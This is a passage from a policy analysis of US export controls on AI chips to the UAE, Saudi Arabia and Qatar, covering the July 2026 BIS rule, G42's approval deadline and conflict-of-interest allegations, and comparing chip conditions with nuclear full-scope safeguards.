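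Kessler defended BIS by pointing to its penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Indictments from its cases also rose, from 112 to 162. These figures are good evidence that BIS now punishes offenders more severely, but weaker evidence that it finds most of them. The largest penalties concerned chipmaking equipment and design software rather than AI chips in data centres.

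Responding to critics of the UAE's higher export status, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate. The company says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). When G42 announced its tracking plans, Al Kaissi argued that verification should be "engineered directly into the compute layer" (the data centre's hardware and software).

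This is a reasonable answer to a shortage of inspectors, since a machine, unlike an officer in Dubai, can keep records around the clock. But BIS would need engineers who could test the system and notice when its records were inconsistent. Kessler's budget request includes 38 more engineers and technical experts, who would mainly work on licensing decisions and support enforcement cases across everything BIS controls.

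## Keeping leverage after delivery: the 2026 UAE export rule

The United States has no practical way to recall an AI chip once it is running in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and no published Gulf chip deal gives the United States the right to demand the chips back, a right it has over nuclear goods under its 2009 agreement with the UAE. If a buyer breaks the conditions, American officials can only withhold something the buyer still wants, such as the next shipment, repairs and software, or the right to trade with American companies.

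### How long a cut-off takes to hurt

Suppose a buyer receives 100,000 chips at the start of each year for three years, and each chip works for exactly five years. At the end of the third year the buyer breaks its conditions and the supplier stops selling. The table is an illustration, although Reuters did report a quota of 100,000 chips a year for G42.

| Year | Chips delivered | Working chips | Working chips if deliveries had continued |
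|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |

For two years after the cut-off, the buyer keeps all the computing capacity it already had. Over their lives, the three batches provide 1.5 million chip-years of computing (a chip-year is one chip working for a year). The buyer has used only 600,000 of these when the supplier stops selling, so 60% of the computing remains.

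At first, the buyer loses growth. In year five it has 60% of the chips it had planned on, and an even smaller share of the computing power, because new chips are faster. If each year's model were 40% faster than the last, that share would be about 40%. This would badly hurt a company competing with American clouds for customers, but it would do little to stop a buyer from training a dangerous model. If the chips were GB300s, the 100,000 left in year seven could still complete a training run on the scale of the largest of 2025 in under twelve days.

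The threat of a cut-off influenced G42 while it was waiting for chips. In October 2025, while its licences were stuck at the Commerce Department, a G42 spokesperson promoted the company's "gold-standard" security to Semafor. G42 announced its monitoring plans in February 2026, when it had approval for 35,000 chips and wanted many more. The UAE has also made itself more dependent on American suppliers. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," Ambassador Al Otaiba said in The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

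The chip shortage also helps the supplier, because Nvidia could probably sell a cancelled Gulf order elsewhere. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has warned that the shortage has no immediate solution, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

### Small and large penalties

A supplier needs small penalties for small breaches, because a buyer won't believe that a late report will end the relationship. Licensing let BIS impose such penalties by delaying one shipment, reducing the next quantity or adding a condition, without announcing that anything was wrong.

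Withholding support takes effect more slowly. Nvidia and the server makers supply spare parts and the software updates that fix faults and security holes. Without these the chips would keep working, but the operator would have to take parts from some servers to repair others and would have trouble running new software. US export rules also forbid anyone to service, finance or use goods they know were exported or transferred illegally, so the US government can act against a diverted batch without cutting off everything the buyer owns.

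The law also allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. The largest recent example Kessler gave Congress was a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. That is about the price of 6,300 to 8,400 advanced chips. Collecting such a sum from a foreign company is difficult unless it has assets in the United States or wants to keep doing business there.

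Rented computing is much easier to withdraw. If Microsoft closes a customer's account, the customer loses the computing power at once and has no chips left to use. This is a good reason to have American companies run most of the chips, as the draft UAE quota and the Qatar deal both provide.

The heaviest penalty would be adding G42 to the Entity List, which would cut it off from most American parts and software as well as chips. State Department officials warned against that step in 2023. The war with Iran has since made relations with the UAE more important to Washington, so the threat is probably less believable now.

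### What the July rule changed

BIS's rule for the UAE took effect on 10 July 2026, and the Federal Register published it four days later. It moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. On its own, the move would have ended chip licensing for almost every buyer in the UAE, so BIS wrote a separate requirement for the country. An advanced chip going there still needs a licence unless the final recipient and all the end users are on its approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, which covers:

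- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **Eight US companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips any of them may buy. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so they can put the chips in any of their buildings in the country.

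G42 would still need a licence to transfer chips to a sister company that is not on the list. That makes it harder to move chips the way G42's Chinese investments were moved to Lunate. Even Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centres, is not on the list, whereas the American companies' subsidiaries are included automatically. MGX is not listed either, but BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers.

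Other companies can apply to join. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Unlike ordinary licensing, this procedure gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no formal say, although some Pentagon officials had doubted G42.

BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, across all kinds of goods, and puts the paperwork saving at $950. Fifty applications is not many, but each one let officials ask questions before the goods left. Il Foglio describes the change as a shift from prior permission to checks on users and sites, which BIS has few officers to carry out.

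### Licence-free chips and the conditions that remain

BIS can choose which goods each approved buyer may receive, but the approved-entity list itself sets no security conditions, such as rules on guards, staff, logs or inspections.

The rule sets more conditions on the eight American companies when they import thermal cameras for their data centres than when they import chips. They can import the cameras and other controlled security equipment under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which has its own conditions and record-keeping duties. Those terms do not apply to chips for approved buyers, because these chips need no licence.

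Listed buyers must still comply with Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts sales for weapons programmes and to blacklisted organisations. Since November it has also contained the control on renting to large Chinese customers, the lack of which Il Foglio had criticised in July. But Part 744 mainly restricts who may use the chips and for what, and does not require G42 to vet its engineers or admit inspectors.

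Licences issued before July contained such duties, at least for G42 and Microsoft. Just Security argues that the earlier security conditions no longer apply, and the export regulations support this. Section 750.7(i) generally releases companies from the conditions of an old licence once the same goods can go to them without one, though they remain liable for earlier violations. So the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that Commerce announced for G42's 35,000 chips in November 2025 probably lasted less than eight months, unless G42 also accepted them in a separate agreement.

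Such an agreement may exist. In August two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion. They also asked what changes in Emirati conduct had justified the upgrade (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). (Their letter wrongly describes groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to arms embargoes, which apply to group D:5.) If the governments have a confidential agreement, it could restore much of what the list leaves out, but other countries cannot learn from it and Congress cannot easily check whether the UAE is complying.

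The 2025 framework remains a political commitment, and G42 has its voluntary monitoring scheme. Of the three arrangements, only the Microsoft agreement is known to carry a financial penalty. However, Microsoft's bargaining position has weakened because G42 can now buy directly from Nvidia and has less to lose from a dispute with Microsoft.

BIS can also change the list. Export rules like this one are exempt from the usual public notice and comment, so BIS could remove a company as quickly as it added one. It can also tell an exporter by letter that a particular shipment needs a licence, if it sees a risk that Part 744 covers. Using these powers takes more resolve than leaving a licence application undecided. Under licensing, officials could keep chips from G42 by doing nothing, but now they have to act to stop the supply, and removing G42 from the list would be a public rebuke to a defence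 partner.

### The April 2027 deadline

The expiry date gives Washington some of that leverage back, though the deadline is not firm. Under a note in the regulation, the approval of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS states that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The note itself does not mention nationality.

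G42 could therefore remain Emirati, apply in February and keep its access without a gap, if officials were willing. Even if it became American, it would apparently still need BIS to issue a notice by that date.

BIS did not define a "U.S. company". The rule calls the eight American companies "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that a head office matters, but G42 could open a U.S. head office without changing who runs it. Registration in the United States would be even weaker evidence that a company is American. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a critical report from Senate Banking Democrats in June 2026, two companies associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, both called Aryam Investment 1, were set up in late 2024, one in Abu Dhabi and the other in Delaware.

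A deadline without a cap also encourages G42 to buy early. Any chips it receives by 6 April will keep working for years, whatever BIS decides. Electricity and chip supply will limit how many it can install. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus has room for two to three times the November 2025 allowance. If G42 filled it before the deadline, Washington would have little leverage over that part, though it would still have leverage over the rest of the 5 GW campus.

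The deadline puts pressure on G42 but almost none on the government behind it, because the approval for UAE government agencies has no expiry date. If G42 lost its approval, the armed forces could still buy chips without a licence. They could not simply pass the chips to G42, because their approval excludes contractors, but the state could build up its own computing power.

### Why Washington agreed

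The official reasons have more to do with the war with Iran than with data-centre security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign against Iran. According to The Wall Street Journal (2026), the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

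Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Journal, reported that after the war began they approached the White House directly and pointed to India, which had gained better trading terms after the United States made it a major defence partner in 2016. Al Bayan reported that the UAE called the upgrade a sign of mutual trust.

Military help is poor evidence that chips will be safe in the UAE, though it is an understandable reason to reward an ally. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same objection in the Journal. BIS also cites the UAE's export controls and its commitment to prevent diversion, but the only specific commitment in the announcement is the UAE's renewed promise to make matching investments in American data centres. Just Security found no new Emirati promises on security and no visible concession on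 China or Russia.

In a letter of 5 August published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career BIS officials who warned that technology could reach China. Warren also pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and said that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one. This is a fair criticism of the process because membership would have given Washington some outside evidence about the UAE's export controls, though none of the four groups inspects data centres.

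### The dispute over World Liberty Financial

Democrats offer another explanation. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial for a reported $500 million. Trump, his envoy Steve Witkoff and their sons had founded the crypto firm. According to the Senate Democrats' report, at least $187 million went upfront to the Trump family's companies and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

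World Liberty gained more business that spring when MGX used its stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. USD1 is a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin keeps the dollars that customers pay for it and can earn interest on them. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million, and the report cites a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of this would go to the Trump family.

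The report lists ten later government decisions that benefited the UAE, including the May 2025 chip agreement and the approval for G42 that November. Some of the ten are weak evidence. For example, the Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, and American chip companies had their own reasons for wanting it ended. BIS's promise about MGX, which came a few weeks after the report, is harder to explain because the rule promises favourable review to no other company and BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. Warren called the July decision corrupt.

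The White House denies any connection. When the stake became public early in 2026, its counsel, David Warrington, said the president "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities", and a spokeswoman said his assets were in a trust managed by his children. A spokesman for World Liberty called any link to chip policy "100% false". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) also quotes a person close to Witkoff as saying that he took no part in the G42 negotiations but was briefed on them.

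The White House again denied a conflict of interest in July. Emirati officials also denied that their investments had shaped the policy, according to *US lawmakers question Trump's UAE AI chip policy change* (2026), a story by the Russian state broadcaster RT relaying the Wall Street Journal. In February, Jacob Helberg of the State Department had given Congress a more substantial answer, TNW reported. He said the accusation assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and that this was untrue because the administration wanted to export AI chips.

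The rule contains no evidence that the crypto dealings influenced it, as CNBC notes in a story reposted by ChinaTechNews, but a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence. Emails and testimony would be more useful. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family, but according to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had.

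The charge remains unproven, and the war could plausibly explain the timing, but the financial ties still weaken American leverage. An official who wanted to remove G42 from the list would be acting against a company whose chairman has put half a billion dollars into the president's family business, and might reasonably worry about the consequences. The UAE also has to worry that a later US government will treat the upgrade as a favour and reverse it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) shows that the dispute was still going on in late November. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena witnesses from January, three months before G42's approval expires.

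### American owners for G42

In July, Emirati officials indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. On 4 September, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW reported that another option was to form a new company in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. By early December, with four months left, G42 had announced no sale.

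A controlling American owner would have powers that Microsoft lacks as a minority investor. It could replace G42's managers, read its records without relying on an audit clause and stop a suspicious rental without first proving a breach in arbitration. The US government could also subpoena the parent company, fine it and prosecute its executives in the United States.

All this depends on control, which a majority of the shares does not guarantee. If ten American funds each held 6% of G42 and one Emirati shareholder held 40%, the Emirati shareholder would win most votes. G42 could also sell non-voting shares. American investors may also not be independent. The American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala already own shares in G42, and Mubadala has been a large investor with Silver Lake since 2020.

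Ownership also creates few specific duties. An American parent could lawfully rent chips to a Chinese company below the November threshold, or drop the reported ban on surveillance if the Emirati government offered enough money, whereas a contract can prohibit both. The parent would also face Microsoft's problem on a larger scale, with tens of billions of dollars of equipment on Emirati land that depended on Emirati power and perhaps on the state as its main customer. In a dispute, it might lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf.

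American control would probably protect better than the present contract against a manager who secretly let in a forbidden customer. It would add little protection against the Emirati state, which could still take over the building. It would also not replace written conditions on staff, logs, customers and inspections.

TNW observes that ownership is attractive to G42 because, unlike a permission, it does not need renewing. The drawback for Washington is that a permanent place on the list would remove the deadline that made G42 negotiate. BIS could add security conditions to G42's entry when it renews the approval in April, and make the approval lapse if control returns to Abu Dhabi. G42 would have good reason to accept these terms while it still has most of the campus to fill.

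## How the Gulf deals measure up to the nuclear condition

Nuclear suppliers and the US government both make sales depend on how the buyer behaves, but the full-scope condition and the Gulf chip deals differ on most other points.

| | Nuclear condition since 1992 | Gulf chip deals |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities | Named companies, data centres and shipments, plus large rentals to Chinese customers |
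| Who sets the terms | Supplier governments by consensus, using the IAEA's model agreement | The US government, buyer by buyer, and Microsoft in its own contract |
| Who inspects | The IAEA | BIS officers if the host agrees, Microsoft's auditors, and the buyer itself |
| Are the terms public? | Yes | Mostly not, apart from general export rules |
| Do all buyers face the same rule? | Yes, except India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | No |
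| How exceptions arise | By consensus, or under narrow clauses on safety and old contracts | BIS amends a list or a rule |
| How long duties last | Normally as long as the country stays in the NPT | Varies; G42's approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS renews it |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Nuclear weapons | Chips or computing power reaching China |

The chip deals are closest to the nuclear condition in their ordinary terms of sale. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) lists what the group's 48 governments ask of a buyer. The buyer must promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, protect them physically, and apply the same conditions to any re-export. The chip deals have rough counterparts in their limits on Chinese users, rules on guarding data centres, and US re-export licensing. A nuclear buyer must also have full-scope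 safeguards, and the chip deals contain nothing similar.

### An agreement that outlasts a president

Under the nuclear condition, the buyer signs a standing agreement with the IAEA, which remains in force whoever governs the supplier country. In 2026 the Trump administration was able to drop the Additional Protocol and the ban on enrichment for Saudi Arabia because those were American demands. Full-scope safeguards stayed because Saudi Arabia owes them to the IAEA, not the United States.

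The chip deals refer to no outside standard. For Qatar, the Commerce Department cited only its own earlier, unpublished terms in the region. The terms can therefore change as much and as quickly as American politics does. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule set a fixed allocation for each Gulf state. Four months later the allocation no longer existed, and by July 2026 G42 needed no licence at all.

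US policy towards China, the main target of the Gulf conditions, has changed too. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers (AI Frontiers, *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, 2025), and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to match. The H200 is a generation behind the Blackwell chips going to the Gulf, but an Emirati official could still fairly ask why G42 should turn away a Chinese customer that Nvidia may be allowed to supply directly.

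American officials considered a general rule. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in 2026 on a draft under which countries wanting 200,000 chips or more might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. If either was enough, a rich country could have paid instead of accepting inspection. By July the administration had given up on a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

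An outside standard has the drawback of changing slowly. The nuclear suppliers took fourteen years to get from their first guidelines to an agreement on full-scope safeguards. Chip rules go out of date much faster, and BIS could require licenses for remote access in November 2026 without asking any other government. An international standard for computing would probably have to set the duties in an agreement and leave the numbers to a technical body that revises them every year or so.

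### The data centre next door

The Gulf terms resemble item-specific safeguards, the weaker nuclear standard that the 1992 condition replaced. Even the most detailed terms, those between Microsoft and G42, are narrow. According to Chavez, a joint committee of the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter, but the agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates. G42's other projects seem to fall outside it.

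Humain could keep every condition on its 35,000 GB300s while the Saudi government trained a large model on Chinese chips in another data centre. Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei, but no published term stops the government from doing so or gives anyone the right to inspect that other data centre. The American chips would even help, because they could take over ordinary commercial work and free the Chinese chips for the uninspected project. Imported reactor fuel can free a country's own uranium in the same way.

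The chip terms are narrower than item-specific safeguards in one respect. Nuclear inspectors track the plutonium that a supplied reactor produces, but no published Gulf term covers the models trained on supplied chips. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled some foreign models trained on American chips, although BIS never enforced that part.

Chavez also describes a slower way out of supervision, which he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then some cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and lawful, but after several of them the operator has a site that American officials have never reviewed in its current form. A full-scope agreement makes drift harder, because the country has to keep its declaration up to date.

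How much the gap matters depends on what the conditions are for. If they are meant to keep American chips away from China, a Saudi data centre full of Huawei chips is a minor problem, since China already has Huawei chips. If they are meant to stop a haven from training dangerous models, that data centre defeats their purpose, because the models could be trained there.

### What China can offer the Gulf

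Nuclear suppliers also had to stop competing on safeguards. Before the London meetings, fifteen governments met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. They wanted common export conditions on a fair commercial basis, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

Chip suppliers have not needed such a pact so far. Nvidia cannot win a Saudi order from AMD by offering looser security, because both need permission from BIS. The other governments that matter are also American partners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China, the supplier outside this group, has agreed to none of the conditions.

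The best recent evidence of what China could supply comes from Egypt. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in August 2026 Huawei was bidding to sell the Egyptian government 2,008 Ascend chips. Of these, 1,408 from its top-end 950 series would go into a cloud for training models, and the other 600, possibly older 910Bs, would run trained models. Huawei proposed to finish the work in twelve months. The sale would be the first confirmed Ascend export. Two months earlier, Huawei was still only considering sales in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

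The whole Egyptian order would match the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. If that means 400, one Nvidia chip is equivalent to about five Huawei Ascends. Matching Humain's allowance of 35,000 GB300s would then take 175,000 Ascends, or 87 orders of this size. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 400 GB300s would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

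Chinese developers are also short of chips at home. The AI company Zhipu had to cap daily new subscriptions to its coding service at 20% of their earlier level after releasing a popular model in December 2025, according to the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. DeepSeek has had frequent service problems that suggest the same shortage. Beijing could still send chips abroad for diplomatic reasons, but it would be taking them from its own companies.

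China has much more to offer in the technology around the chips, such as cloud services and AI models. The UAE's government services platform, TAMM, has relied on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud business has helped the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. In 2026 the Saudi company NHC Innovation signed partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance (TradeArabia, *NHC Innovation inks strategic deals with Chinese majors*, 2026). Saudi Arabia has also turned to the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). None of these deals is necessarily improper, since the American conditions bind Humain and not the Saudi economy as a whole.

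#### Do strict terms push buyers towards China?

Chavez thinks Gulf buyers can turn to Chinese suppliers. He writes that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu "do not wait for U.S. decision-making" and that slow or complicated American controls risk handing them the business. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that Gulf governments could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips if the arrangements stopped suiting them.

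Lawfare doubts that the buyers have much choice because only the United States can supply top chips in large numbers. During Trump's Gulf tour, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that American leverage was probably greater than it would be for years, and that Washington should use it to get legal guarantees from the host governments and limits on their investment in Chinese AI and chips.

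The UAE's behaviour in 2025 supports the doubters. G42 waited six months for its first approval while it had an offer from Huawei, and there was no sign that it bought the Huawei chips. This is only one case, but it is a fairly direct test of the claim, because the delay was probably more irritating than any security rule would have been.

The doubters' case is weaker for the future because Huawei is improving and because small offers can have large political effects. In 2025 Huawei offered Gulf buyers its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the 910C, and a year later it offered Egypt something better than the 910C. The State Department responded to the Egyptian bid by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo. A Gulf negotiator might reasonably conclude that a Chinese offer is worth having even if the chips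 never arrive.

*Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* disputes the related argument that selling American chips freely will tie buyers to American technology as a whole. It calls this a strategy borrowed from 5G that misunderstands AI. A telecoms company that buys Huawei's 5G network usually goes on depending on Huawei for maintenance and upgrades, but the owner of an Nvidia chip can download a Chinese model at any time. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) also says that a strategy based on chips may struggle to counter China's cheap open models.

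So the fear of losing buyers is a poor reason to drop inspections or customer checks in 2026, at least for large orders, but a better reason to decide licences quickly. It also counts against demanding that Gulf states give up Chinese telecoms and cloud services altogether, because China is already a serious competitor in those markets and even Lawfare considers a full break unrealistic.

### India in 2008 and the UAE in 2026

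The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from full-scope safeguards in 2008, and BIS exempted approved Emirati buyers from chip licensing in 2026. In both cases Washington wanted a closer relationship with a strategic partner and cited that partner's promises on export controls, while American companies hoped for sales. Both exemptions also gave neighbours grounds to object.

India, however, put eight more reactors under permanent inspection, a concession that outsiders could count. The other suppliers could see what remained uninspected and judge whether the bargain was worth it. The UAE was excused from licence conditions that neither government has published, so nobody outside can measure what the United States gave up. The UAE made no new security promise as part of the upgrade.

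The two exemptions also have different limits. Suppliers may sell to India only for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Federal Register notice on the UAE lists the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces among those that can receive chips without a licence. The same rule lifted some restrictions on exports for missile systems with a range of 300 kilometres or more, which had applied because the UAE was in Country Group D:4.

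India's exemption did more damage to an established rule than the Gulf deals did. The nuclear suppliers had shared that rule for sixteen years, and breaking it for India weakened their objections to China's reactors in Pakistan. The chip trade had no comparable shared rule. The licence requirement for the UAE was less than three years old, was imposed by the United States alone and came with a presumption of approval. Saudi Arabia may envy the UAE's terms, but the United States broke no promise to other suppliers by granting them.

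The UAE's exemption is easier to undo than India's. BIS could put the UAE back under full licensing with a single notice. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so any member that valued the Indian market could block a return to the old rule.

### Should chips have a nuclear-style rule?

Belfield has made the fullest proposal for one. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that complied could buy as much as it liked, and one that fell out of compliance could return later. The agreement is aimed partly at what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Belfield suggests that countries that regulate their own developers would have little reason to sell chips to a place that undercuts them.

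*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, had already made the comparison. Fissile material and advanced chips are both difficult to make, so governments can control a physical input before the dangerous product exists.

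AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison most directly. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that chips fail this test because smugglers move them, China will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. It adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

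This objection overstates the nuclear suppliers' power. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa built enrichment plants despite them, and India ran its reactors at half capacity rather than give in. Belfield also points out that the goods on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By that measure, chips are easier to control than much of what the nuclear suppliers regulate.

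The point about smuggling is harder to answer. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed would do about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so about 7,900 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in that time. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth perhaps 60,000 chips, more than seven times as many. If a similar share of the world's enriched uranium had gone missing, nobody would call the nuclear system a success. Stricter conditions on honest buyers would not have stopped the smuggling.

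#### Numerous, improving and rentable

An inspector can check a random sample, which makes the large number of chips less of a problem. Counting is still difficult because a small share of a large stock is enough to matter. About 3,200 GB300s, roughly 1% of the chips promised to Qatar, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year.

Belfield sees the yearly improvement in chips as an advantage, because a country cannot stockpile them for long and has to keep coming back to the suppliers. But improvement also makes any fixed threshold outdated. The IAEA has used 25 kg of uranium-235 as its measure for decades, since the physics of a bomb does not change. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, the 3,200 chips would fall to 400 after three years, and to 200 if chips had also doubled in speed. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which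 would bring more and more ordinary data centres under inspection.

Remote use is the most serious of the three. Uranium can't be enriched remotely, so inspectors who know where it is know most of what they need. But an unauthorized customer can use chips over the internet even when the chips are where they should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that today's export controls rely on an ability to verify users, detect diversion and prevent cloud access that the controls do not provide.

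Some researchers want to build that ability into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips sold outside a group of member states could prove that their owners were keeping to the agreed uses. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easier exports for chips with certified security features. Possible features include a limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical, and a licence that the chip must renew to keep working. These features could make American conditions much stronger, but only for chips that have them, which Huawei's would not. They would therefore improve item-specific safeguards but could not replace full-scope ones.

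#### What the critics would keep

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept that governments can control who gets enough chips to train the most advanced models. Their main objections concern what happens after training. Nuclear engineers can run a power reactor without making bomb material, but the same AI model can help design a drug or a nerve agent. And once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it.

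*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes the last point. Information about bomb design has spread, but a country still needs fissile material to use it. Someone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, which may be very few. A supply condition therefore has to work before or during training. This limit seems more important than the disputes about how closely a chip resembles uranium, because it applies even to a perfectly enforced condition.

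The two sides' practical proposals are more similar than their titles suggest. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider notifying each other of large training runs, an idea borrowed from a US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Belfield wants developers to notify regulators before such runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, also finds that the analogy can be useful where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

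### What full-scope computing safeguards would require

If chip suppliers adopted a full-scope condition, Saudi Arabia would need an agreement in force with an inspection body before it could receive another shipment. Belfield's agency does not exist, so suppliers might at first accept a regional arrangement, as the nuclear suppliers did for Argentina and Brazil. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar could inspect one another's data centres together with officials from supplier countries, and their rivalry would give them a reason to look carefully.

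The kingdom would then declare every large concentration of AI chips on its territory, whoever made or owned them. The declaration would cover Humain, Amazon, xAI, universities, ministries and any data centre with Huawei chips. A sensible threshold might be the 12 million TPP that BIS already uses for remote access, equivalent to 200 GB300s. Someone trying to hide the 3,200 chips needed for a year-long run of 10^26 operations would have to split them between at least 16 undeclared sites and connect those sites with very fast links.

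Military computing would be a difficult exception. Full-scope nuclear safeguards cover peaceful activities, and a country without nuclear weapons has promised not to run a weapons programme outside them. Armed forces, by contrast, have many lawful uses for AI chips and will not want foreigners to see what those uses are. But if inspectors had to stay out entirely, a government could put its largest training runs on a military base. A workable compromise might limit the total amount of military computing and let inspectors count the chips and read the electricity meter without learning what the machines were doing.

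Inspectors would also have to look for anything the kingdom had left out of its declarations. In the nuclear system, the Additional Protocol gives assurance that declarations are "both correct and complete", as the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University puts it. For chips, a registry of sales would help, and Belfield thinks one could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The registry would miss Chinese chips unless Huawei took part, so inspectors would also need electricity records and the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice. At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, 3,200 GB300s would draw 6 to 9 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the grid operator. About 16,000 Ascends, eight times as many as Huawei offered Egypt, could do the same work and would probably draw more power.

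A list of chips would not be enough, for the reason already given. Saudi developers would have to notify the inspectors before any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs on computers they rented abroad. Full-scope nuclear safeguards are a precedent for including runs abroad, since they cover material under a state's control anywhere. Foreign cloud companies would have to report large Saudi customers so that someone could check the developers' notifications.

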